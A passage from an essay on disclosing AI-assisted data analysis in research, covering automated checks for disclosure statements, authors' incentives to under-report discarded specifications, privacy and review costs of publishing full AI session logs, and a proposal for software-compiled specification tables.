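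Journals can at least check easily whether a paper includes a disclosure statement. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract disclosures from over 22,000 computer science papers, and the results perfectly matched those of human readers on a sample of 100 papers. Similar software could flag a missing statement about prompts, but it could not detect whether an author had left out 99 specifications.

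Authors also have reasons to disclose little. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) points out that disclosure statements take effort to write and that authors worry about how their AI use will look. The European Commission cites evidence that readers may score writing lower when they know AI helped, and urges institutions to prevent this. Authors could face a similar penalty for reporting discarded specifications. One who reports running 100 specifications may look worse than one who ran as many but reported only one, unless the journal asks everyone for the number.

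### The cost and privacy of full logs

Publishing complete logs would reveal more than any statement, but it could also expose private data. An AI analyst often begins by printing a few rows of the file, which in the tutoring study might include pupils' names, marks and attendance. Later output may identify a pupil without a name, for example by listing the only pupil in a subgroup. Sharing the data with the AI may also be a problem, even if the logs are never published. The European Commission advises researchers not to give other people's personal data to an external AI system without consent or another lawful basis. Logs may also contain licensed data or ideas for the author's next paper.

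Session messages are cheap to store, but reading and redacting them takes a lot of work. Bertran and colleagues set a limit of 250 messages per run, and 20 sessions of that length would leave a reviewer with 5,000 messages. Another model could search them, although the AI auditors tested so far have missed many faults and raised false alarms.

A journal could avoid much of this by publishing the specifications separately from the conversation, in a table with one row for each specification that gives the outcome, sample, control variables, estimate and standard error. For the tutoring paper this would be 100 rows with no pupil's record in them, though the journal would still have to check for very small subgroups. The prompts could appear alongside the table with personal details removed, and the full logs could go to a restricted archive open to editors and investigators. Software should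 compile the table during the analysis, because an author who writes it afterwards can leave out the same specifications she left out of the paper.
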